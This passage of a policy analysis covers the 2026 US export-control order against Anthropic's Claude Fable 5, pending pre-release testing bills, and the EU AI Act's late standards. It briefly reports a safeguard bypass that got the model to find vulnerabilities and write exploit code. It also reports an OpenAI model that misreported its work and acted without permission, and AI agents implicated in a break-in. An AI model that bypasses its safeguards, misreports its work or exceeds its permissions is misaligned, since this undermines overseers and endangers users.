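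The order was also much broader than one of the provisions behind it, the regulation on military intelligence, which concerns a defined set of countries. The letter covered foreign nationals from everywhere, so a Canadian hospital needed a licence just as a Chinese army unit did. News Anyway cites an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, which also read the letter as covering any foreign person inside or outside the United States. William Reinsch, who held the CSIS chair in international business, objects more to the policy than to its legal reach. His *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* concludes that a country does better to advance faster itself than to hinder its rivals.

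Rozenshtein nevertheless finds the legal framework plausible on its face. Courts may never settle the matter, because Commerce withdrew the controls a week after the company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23.

Events before and after the order make Commerce's reading look weaker. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not reach that far. BIS had argued for the bill, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In November BIS issued a rule on remote access anyway, but it covers computing power in data centres, not the use of a finished model. The rule also deletes the entry for model weights from the control list, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Biden administration had created that entry, and the Trump administration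 had already said it would not enforce it. The published regulations therefore give developers no more guidance on when BIS might restrict a model than they did in June.

These legal doubts did not help Anthropic at the time. It disabled the models within hours because waiting for a court to decide what "release" means would have risked criminal penalties.

### What the bypass showed

Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. Kessler would not confirm this to Congress. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call"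 but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and when members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

The fullest public account of the government's reasons comes from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks called Amazon's finding grave and said it made a cyber weapon operable. By Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused. Lutnick's letters are less specific. They refer to "diversion risks", which he judged Anthropic had addressed, but the published extracts do not specify which of the model's capabilities were unacceptable.

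There is a reasonable case for concern even without those details. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5's safety therefore depended on its safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if users could easily bypass those safeguards, the model could pose a risk that would prompt a government to intervene if another technology posed it.

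Anthropic disputed almost all of this, but it is an interested party. It was losing sales of its newest product and had filed confidentially to go public less than two weeks earlier. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said that the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It also said that outside testers, including the US government and AISI, had helped to attack the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic said that applying the same bar to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

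By June 30 the company had compared Fable 5 with other models. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack.

Some outsiders took Anthropic's side. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security. CEPA, a think tank, argued that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the repairs every day. However, accounts of the finding differ. Mondaq, which relies on public reporting, describes a bypass that made it possible to find previously unknown vulnerabilities and write working attack code.

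Much of the disagreement comes from the lack of a shared metric for judging the bypass. Anthropic judged it by how much it added to what attackers could already do with other models, while the government seems to have judged it by whether the safeguards had failed. Anthropic's comparison is relevant to the harm from these particular vulnerabilities, but it does not show that the same bypass would fail on harder tasks, where Fable 5 can do things the other models cannot.

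Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and it responds that the bypass got into this margin without reaching the dangerous abilities. An outside evaluator could have checked this claim by trying the bypass on plainly offensive tasks. Anthropic reports that the bypass exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but does not say how hard anyone tried to get further with it.

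The prediction that all releases would stop is less convincing. The government never said that it required perfect safeguards, and it cleared Fable 5 while Anthropic was still saying that no model could be fully resistant. A rule that did require perfect safeguards would block every frontier model, because, as Reddie and Anthropic agree, nobody can build them.

### What changed before clearance

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after Fable 5 returned, some users complained about restricted coding tasks and refusals of basic biology questions.

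It is unclear how much the classifier improved safety. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that the company says could find the same vulnerabilities. An attacker may therefore have lost very little, unless Anthropic's comparison is wrong and the method could have unlocked more of Fable 5's abilities, in which case the classifier closed a serious gap. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. That would make it harder to understand why the old ones justified an order, but the claim comes only from Anthropic.

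The company made several promises about later models as well:

- It will give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will investigate significant bypasses quickly, notify officials and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will send the government its reports on threats before it publishes them.
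- It will provide staff and computing power for government testing and joint research.

Lutnick's letters mention these promises only in general terms. In his June 30 letter, he wrote that Anthropic had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" and had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Three days earlier, Wingrove and Metz (2026) had written in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that it was unclear what the company had to do to satisfy officials.

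### Whether another developer could follow the same standard

Anthropic reported the 99% figure for one technique, and the government has not said that it required that result. Another developer's model will have different weaknesses, so that developer could not use the figure to work out how many bypasses it must fix or how serious a bypass must be to need fixing.

Anthropic acknowledged that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak. It began drafting a way to score a jailbreak's severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, using four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily people can discover the method.

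On Anthropic's account, the method Amazon found added nothing to existing tools and worked only for a narrow task, so it would score low on the June draft's first two criteria. But it might score high on the other two, because a plain request to find and fix flaws takes no special knowledge to discover and perhaps little effort to use. The draft did not say how to combine the four scores or what total should take a model off the market. The companies that wrote the draft also have a stake in how those rules are set. Anthropic and Google sell frontier models, and Amazon had a large investment in Anthropic when it reported the bypass.

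The episode resembles a duty to respond to findings more than a threshold. Officials had a finding, Anthropic responded to it, and they accepted the response. But officials had not defined in advance what response would be adequate, so Anthropic could not know when it had done enough.

According to S&P Global, Kessler told the committee that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if its developer does not share it early under President Trump's voluntary order of June 2. The possibility of restriction makes early sharing considerably less voluntary. Sharing also does not protect a developer from a later letter, since Anthropic says the government had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and the model was still ordered off the market.

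### The staged release of GPT-5.6 Sol

The closest comparison is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose abilities METR could not reliably measure. On June 26, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it would first release Sol to a small group of partners approved by the administration. Ghaffary and Eastland report that the government had requested the limited release. OpenAI released the model more widely in July. It called the arrangement a short-term step and, according to Axios, said the government's reviews were not sustainable.

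| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| When the government intervened | After general release | Before general release |
| How | A binding licence requirement | A request that OpenAI accepted |
| Effect | All customers lost access | Most customers waited |
| Wider access | July 1 | July |

The administration could say that it treated the companies alike and used force only against the one that refused. According to Bove, Politico reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. But OpenAI agreed to its limits two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models offline, so its cooperation is weak evidence that the request was reasonable.

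Other evidence points to unequal treatment. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, although Anthropic said that model could find the same vulnerabilities. Relations between Anthropic and the administration were also poor. In March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order.

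Yet the government did not restrict Opus 4.8 either. If officials had only wanted to punish Anthropic, they could have restricted that model too. If they had wanted to keep the abilities described in Amazon's report away from foreigners, they should have restricted both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The choice of targets fits better with a worry about what else Fable 5 might do without its safeguards. That worry would also apply to Sol if Sol's safeguards blocked similar abilities, but the government has published no comparison of the two.

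Just Security suggested that Commerce could end the speculation about its motives by publishing guidance on the threat, how to remove it, and whether other models might face the same restrictions. At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules for all. Anthropic also wants such rules. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei argued that the government should have the power to block a model that poses unacceptable risks in light of an outside assessment, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. No statute sets up such a system for BIS, and only Congress can pass one.

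## US federal bills that would put government testing before release

Several bills in Congress would replace private letters, like the one that stopped Claude Fable 5, with a mandatory review for every leading developer. The American AI Security Act would assign this review to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks. Other proposals rely on the Energy Department, a federal judge, or officials whom senators have not yet chosen. None of the bills contains a complete standard, so each has to specify who judges a model and what happens to it in the meantime.

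### A model's path through the American AI Security Act

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill in the House on November 10, 2026. According to MeriTalk, a developer would go through these steps:

1. Before release, the developer gives the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.
2. The NSA has 30 days to examine whether the model could enable serious cyber threats or help somebody build a chemical, biological or radiological weapon.
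3. The government may extend the review once, by another 30 days.
4. The NSA makes recommendations, which the developer generally has to carry out before it deploys the model.
5. If the government misses its deadline, the developer may deploy the model anyway.

A developer that substantially modifies a model has to start again from the first step.

If this had been the law when Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, and the NSA had used all 60 days, Anthropic would have had to hand over the model by April 10. The NSA might have found the bypass that Amazon reported after the launch, and could then have recommended the classifier that Anthropic later trained in less than three weeks. But it might also have missed the bypass, since Anthropic says government testers had already attacked the safeguards before release. The review would also have ended at launch, so it would have done little about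 a fault discovered three days later.

The rule on modifications could delay safety fixes. If the new classifier had counted as a substantial modification, Anthropic might have had to wait up to 60 days before offering customers a safer model. The Commerce Department, which would write the regulations, could avoid this by exempting urgent fixes.

### What the bill fixes and what it leaves open

The bill specifies who reviews a model, which dangers count and how long the review may take. The Commerce Department would work out the details in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. MeriTalk's summary includes no metric or pass mark, so reviewers would have to decide how much help with a cyberattack is too much and which safeguards are enough.

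The NSA's recommendations for each model would therefore take the place of a standard. The agency could tell one company to strengthen its filters and another to limit a function to trusted customers, which would not be possible with a single pass mark. But developers could not know beforehand what the agency would recommend. The NSA would also have a veto if it could recommend keeping a model off the market, which the summary does not rule out.

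Some known problems fall outside the listed dangers. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest about its work and went ahead without permission. Neither fault is a cyber or weapons capability, so the NSA might have cleared a model that OpenAI would not release. Like any condition on release, the review would also miss harm during internal testing.

### Release by default at the deadline

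Letting developers deploy a model when the agency misses its deadline protects them from an agency that never decides, but it also allows them to release models that the agency hasn't finished checking. Whether this is a good tradeoff depends on what the agency would do with more time.

As before, *p* is the probability that a model is unsafe and *H* the harm if it goes out. Let *b* be the benefit that the public loses through one more month of delay, and *q* the chance that another month of review would find the danger and lead the developer to remove it. The extra month is worth its cost when

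*pqH* > *b*.

If the harm would be 1,000 times the cost of a month's delay, and reviewers have an even chance of finding the danger in that month, the delay is worthwhile whenever *p*, the chance that the model is dangerous, is above 0.2%. If the agency is so short of staff that *q*, the chance of finding the danger, is only 1%, *p* has to be above 10%. Release by default is therefore reasonable when no one is reviewing the file, but dangerous when reviewers are halfway through investigating a serious fault. A law could distinguish the two cases by letting the agency hold a model past the deadline only if it gives the developer a written finding of a specific danger.

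A developer could gain from the 30-day deadline by supplying documents late, unless the 30 days start only when its submission is complete. Officials running out of time could issue broad recommendations on the last day to avoid blame for clearing a dangerous model, so a model could still be wrongly blocked even though release is the default.

### Three other designs

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to submit their most powerful models to an Energy Department testing programme before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill does not set a score that a model must reach, so a developer that cooperated could still release a model that did badly. This is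 weak protection against a model known to be dangerous, but it would give the government test results from every leading developer, which it lacks under voluntary agreements.

Anthropic's draft bill would allow only a federal judge to halt a model, and only after finding a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A judge is better protected from political pressure than an agency head. However, judges cannot test models themselves, so they would have to choose between the forecasts of the government's experts and the developer's.

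Senate negotiators are working on a bill that would let the government block certain AI models it judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Reuters's sources were two Senate aides and two other people who knew about the talks. The bill would also place a duty of care on developers, who would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court. In September the negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

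Anthropic's draft and the Senate draft both involve courts, but they put the burden of delay on different parties. Under the Senate draft, a company would go to court after officials had blocked its model, and would lose sales while it waited for a ruling. Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a judge before blocking a model, so the public would bear the risk during the wait if the model was already on sale. A judge could limit the lost sales or the public risk with a temporary order, but would have to issue it before hearing the full evidence.

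| Design | Who tests | What triggers coverage | What counts as failing | Who decides on release | What happens when time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Commerce rules for covered foundation models | Not carrying out the NSA's recommendations | NSA, through its recommendations | The developer may deploy |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | More than 10^26 training operations | Not taking part in testing | Developer, once it has taken part | No deadline for a decision |
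| Anthropic's draft | Whoever supplies evidence to the court | A risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape | A foreseeable, near-term risk above the stated harm levels | Federal judge | The model stays available unless a judge halts it |
| Senate draft | In dispute | The most advanced capabilities | A government judgement that the model is unsafe | Government, subject to challenge in court | Not settled |
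| Executive order of June 2 (voluntary) | Government agencies | Classified thresholds for cyber capability | Nothing | Developer | The developer may go ahead after at most 30 days |
| White House accord (voluntary) | External auditor | Signing the accord | Nothing with legal effect | Developer | No deadline |

Other bills would let officials act after release. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers both the development and deployment of frontier models. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", even if the developer uses it only internally. This power could apply to an experiment like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, which the NSA review would miss. But officials would have to know about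 the danger before they could act, and testing a model before release is one way to discover it.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. It therefore probably would not have applied to the start of the Hugging Face break-in, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents were involved.

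### Which models a law would cover

Legislators can decide which models need testing without first agreeing on what counts as a safe result. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would cover any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations per second would take about four months to do that many. A developer can work out in advance whether its model is covered, and a court can check the answer. But training compute does not measure danger, and as better methods let developers get the same abilities from fewer operations, a fixed threshold will miss more of the models that warrant testing.

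Senator Mark Warner's bill (2026) would instead define frontier models by what they can do. It would cover any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, national economic security, or public health or safety. This definition would catch a cheap but dangerous model, but officials would often have to test a model to learn whether the definition covers it. Including models that could be modified widens the definition further, since others can retrain an open-weight model for purposes its developer never intended. The bill would create an AI Risk Board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, within 90 days of enactment.

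The AI Kill Switch Act would cover a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if the operator offers it to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The revenue test spares small companies, but it suits a shutdown power better than a release condition. A new model has no revenue from the year before its launch, so a release rule with this test might let it launch without review.

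Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Crowell & Moring report that the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems, and keep operating when a person tries to shut it down. Current models already meet the first two to some degree. Without a threshold for each ability and a rule on how many a model must have, officials could apply the ban to products already on sale or to almost nothing.

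### The voluntary arrangements and the comparison with drugs

President Trump's voluntary executive order of June 2 applies to models above classified thresholds for cyber capability, according to ML Strategies, a government-relations firm. The thresholds identify models the government wants to see early and don't set a standard that models must pass. Keeping the thresholds secret may stop attackers from learning which abilities worry the government most, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat companies alike.

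The order also includes measures to reduce the harm a released model could do. It gives several agencies 30 days to prioritise defending federal computer systems, and directs Homeland Security to expand access to AI defensive tools for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These measures could help even if a dangerous model comes from a developer that never took part in testing.

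In the *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (Rep. Gottheimer's office, 2026), Gottheimer acknowledges that "good actors" worked with the government after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, but says the country cannot rely on everybody to do so. The threat of export controls already puts pressure on companies that would rather not take part, which complicates his case for a law. But a statute would give that pressure a firmer legal basis and make the duty clearer to both companies and the government.

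On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court. An auditor could still expose a company that broke its own rules but could not stop a release.

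Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to Trump, has compared government review of AI models with drug approval. Neither voluntary arrangement works that way, since a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The American AI Security Act comes closer because its review is compulsory, but an AI model could go on sale if the review missed its deadline, while a drug stays off the market when the FDA runs late. The FDA also applies a legal test that Congress wrote, whereas the NSA would make recommendations without a published standard.

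### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Critics worry that reviews would slow American companies. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra about 75 days later, on November 17. A review of 30 to 60 days would take up 40% to 80% of that interval, and a company that releases updates often could have a model under review almost all the time.

Gottheimer replies that his bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation" but about deploying it safely, New Jersey 101.5 reports in *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The bill's time limit on reviews supports his claim more than the slogan does. Developers can also use the review period to finish other work. If the NSA had started testing GPT-6.2 Astra when SecureBio did, 22 days before release, a 30-day review would have delayed the launch by eight days and a 60-day review by 38.

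Even a short delay may matter if foreign companies don't face it. Gottheimer says the United States can beat China while protecting Americans. He has proposed a companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. Private companies could still download those models, so the second bill would not remove the competitive pressure on American developers.

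A more serious problem is that officials could favour one company over another. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which was already in open dispute with Anthropic when Commerce restricted Fable 5. If the law doesn't set the grounds for a recommendation, officials could demand more of a company they dislike and call the difference technical. Gottheimer has stressed continued information sharing and briefings for Congress. Briefings might expose unfair treatment, but a developer that is losing sales needs a faster remedy. The Senate draft's right to challenge a decision in court is a better safeguard, especially if officials have to give written reasons that a judge can compare across companies.

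A compulsory review may also help large firms, because a company with several successful products can wait two months to release the next one, while a start-up with a single model may run out of money. The sponsors of several bills respond by covering only the biggest or most capable systems. The Senate draft would mainly affect Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which Reuters named as the American companies with the most advanced models. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the FRONTIER Act would put the lightest requirements on companies that only use other developers' tools. These limits protect most small companies today, but would not help a small developer that built a frontier model.

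The government may not have enough people to do the testing. Congress has not formally authorised CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that a House discussion draft in June would have done so and given it $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. The American AI Security Act relies instead on the NSA, which already has cyber specialists and staff with security clearances. But if five developers each submitted a model every three months and reviews took 45 days on average, the NSA would have two or three reviews under way at any time, on top of its intelligence work.

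Gottheimer opposes giving the job to private evaluators because he thinks they lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviewers. He is probably right about classified weapons information. His case is weaker for cyber capabilities, since private researchers already test models for the companies and an Amazon team found the Fable 5 bypass. Congress could guard against a shortage of NSA staff by funding the reviews in the same law, or by letting the agency use outside evaluators for tests that don't require classified information.

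### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won control of both houses in the midterm elections, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

| Proposal | Position in late November 2026 |
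|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced in September 2025, not enacted |
| Anthropic's draft | A company proposal that needs a sponsor in Congress to become a bill |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation when last reported, in September |

The elections disrupted the Senate negotiations. Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, were running the talks with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune and Cruz will lose those posts when Democrats take control in January. Klobuchar had insisted that any agreement require developers to work with government experts to verify and test models, which is closer to compulsory testing than a duty of care alone would be. Democrats will still need at least four Republican votes to reach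 the 60 required to stop opponents from delaying a bill by filibuster.

The bills will also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. By Lau and colleagues' figures, an override would take at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 more votes in the House. Trump's June order expressly avoided licensing, so a bill that lets an agency withhold permission to release a model seems unlikely to get his support without major concessions. Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

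In one exit poll from the elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but it is unclear what they want Congress to do. The question combined the two subjects, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, so many may have been thinking more about electricity bills than model safety.

House members who will have more power in January are pursuing several approaches. Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wants to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends. He is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who helped develop the FRONTIER Act, published an outline of a revised version on November 19. She may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original, because he has not agreed to the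 changes.

The original FRONTIER Act and Trahan's revision differ on state laws as well as safety. The original would stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, while the revision would override only weaker state laws. The FRONTIER Act came from a wider House draft, the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides so much state law. The Senate draft would also override state laws, so supporters of federal testing may have to decide how much state protection they would give up to get it.

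Outside audits have better prospects than an NSA review. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, says that both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing, and that Congress could move quickly on them. There is no comparable agreement on letting an agency hold back a model's release. Even the bills with broader support have moved slowly, with eleven from the Great American AI Act package clearing the House Science Committee in the summer but none reaching the House floor by mid-September.

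## The EU AI Act: legal duties that arrived before their technical standards

While Congress debates its bills, the European Union already has a binding law, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. It sets separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. High-risk systems are AI products for sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications or recognising faces. Before sale, providers (the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name) will have to show that the systems meet legal requirements. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, need no approval before release, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can investigate them and have them taken off the market.

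Legislators wrote the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and for the most advanced models before technical standards for either existed. They later postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For the most advanced models, a voluntary code partly substitutes for a standard.

### How the EU turns a general requirement into a standard

Since 1985 EU product laws have contained only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards, according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For high-risk AI the method has five steps:

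1. The law states a requirement in general terms. Article 15 of the AI Act, for example, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity".
2. The Commission asks European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to write the details. Their members are national standards organisations.
3. Committees of experts, many of them from industry, draft the standard.
4. The Commission checks the result against its request and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
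5. Under Article 40, authorities must then presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

A standard for face recognition could specify how to count false matches and how many are too many. But it doesn't have to include a number, and if it only described how a company should manage risk, the company would choose its own limit. Providers may also prove compliance without following the standard.

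The legal requirement applies from its starting date even if the standard is late. The provider then has to decide what "appropriate" accuracy means and defend that decision to a regulator or a court. It loses the presumption that it has complied and, in some cases, the right to assess its own product.

### Who assesses a high-risk system

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets the law. The provider either does the assessment itself or hires a notified body, a private organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out which route applies. The 2026 amendments changed the rules for AI in regulated products.

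| Type of system | If the provider fully applies harmonised standards | If no harmonised standards or common specifications exist |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems that identify people remotely, sort them into categories or infer emotions | The provider chooses between assessing itself and hiring a notified body | A notified body must assess the system |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider assesses itself | The provider assesses itself |
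| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law | The same procedure, but without any option to assess itself that depends on using standards |

For biometric systems, Article 43 requires review by an outside organization, called a notified body, when there is no standard. This is reasonable, since a company should not both interpret a vague requirement and judge whether it has met it. But the notified body would have no standard either, so it would have to form its own view of appropriate accuracy. Because providers may generally choose any notified body, they could look for the most lenient one. Providers of systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities do not have this choice, because a public authority acts as the notified body.

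The same reasoning ought to apply to hiring software, where the provider assesses itself with or without a standard. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Capacity matters because products that require outside assessment cannot be sold if no one is available to assess them. A biometric provider that cannot find a notified body has to wait, whereas the American AI Security Act would let a developer release its model if the NSA ran out of time.

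The 2026 amendments are meant to increase the number of assessors. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can, under certain conditions, assess the AI in those products, but they must apply for authorisation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. Their record on medical devices is mixed.

The amendments also prevent providers from seeking out a lenient assessor in one group of cases. If a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, becomes responsible for any outside assessment. The Commission must delegate the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. The provider still pays the fee, but the Commission can withdraw work from a body that performs badly.

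A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn after sale, a provider can avoid reassessment by describing the expected changes in its original documents. An unplanned safety fix could still count as a substantial modification and require a new assessment, a problem the American bill shares.

### The Commission's fallback

According to the European Commission's *Article 41*, the Commission may adopt its own "common specifications" if standards are unavailable or late, do not comply with its request, or do not adequately address fundamental rights. It must first give the standards bodies a chance to do the work, and it may step in only if it does not expect a suitable standard within a reasonable period. It must also consult an advisory forum and put its draft to a committee of member states.

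Common specifications create the same presumption of compliance as a harmonised standard. If the Commission adopted them for biometric systems, providers that applied them could assess themselves again. Article 41 also covers the duties on general-purpose models, so the Commission could use it to replace part of the voluntary code with official rules.

Despite the delays, Commission officials told EU lawmakers that they were not considering common specifications, according to MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*. There are practical reasons to hesitate, since the Commission would need many of the same scarce experts and companies might have to adapt twice if a harmonised standard followed soon after. But common specifications are of little use as a fallback if the Commission won't adopt them when standards are late.

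### Late standards and the 2026 postponement

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, and set a deadline of April 30, 2025. In January 2025 it gave notice of a revised request, *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025). The two bodies missed the April deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026, including skipping a separate final vote on drafts that did well in an earlier ballot.

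The Commission has little power to hurry the standards bodies. Article 40, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, requires it to ask them for "evidence of their best efforts" to meet the law's objectives for standards, but sets no penalty if they fail.

The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union postponed the legal deadlines instead, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on July 27, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. The regulation delayed duties for the listed uses, including biometrics and hiring, by 16 months, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. It delayed duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2, 2028.

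The new dates are fixed. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the duties would have started earlier if the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and on the same two dates at the latest. That could have shortened the wait, but companies would not have known their deadline until the Commission decided. Fixed dates let companies plan, but if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice in 2027.

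### Whether it was right to wait

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union argued for delay because late standards, national authorities and assessment systems had made the rules more burdensome than expected. They also warned that without supporting guidance, member states could apply the rules differently. Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that enforcement depends partly on national authorities. Some of these authorities have begun to write their own guidance. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a *Conformity assessment guideline*, for example, but a company that followed it could still face a stricter interpretation in another country.

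Article 43 provides a better argument. Without harmonised standards, it would have required a notified body to assess every new biometric system while the assessment system was behind schedule. Safe products might have stayed off the market only because nobody was available to check them.

That argument does not apply to hiring or credit software, whose providers could have assessed their own systems in August 2026. They would have faced legal uncertainty, but they would not have been barred from the market. Legislators could have kept the original date for these systems and delayed only those that needed an outside assessor. They could also have started the duties on time and limited fines while standards were missing, so that providers at least had to document their systems' risks.

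The 16-month delay will leave more systems exempt even after the duties begin, because systems already on sale by then don't have to comply until their design changes significantly. Suppose a company first sells a hiring tool on December 1, 2027. It can keep selling new copies of that version without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a competitor that launches a day later has to comply. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements. The exemption matters less for software that changes often, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.

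A delay can also weaken the pressure on the people writing the standards. Companies on the committees may benefit if late standards postpone their duties. That doesn't show that anyone stalled on purpose, and the fixed dates limit what a company could gain by stalling now.

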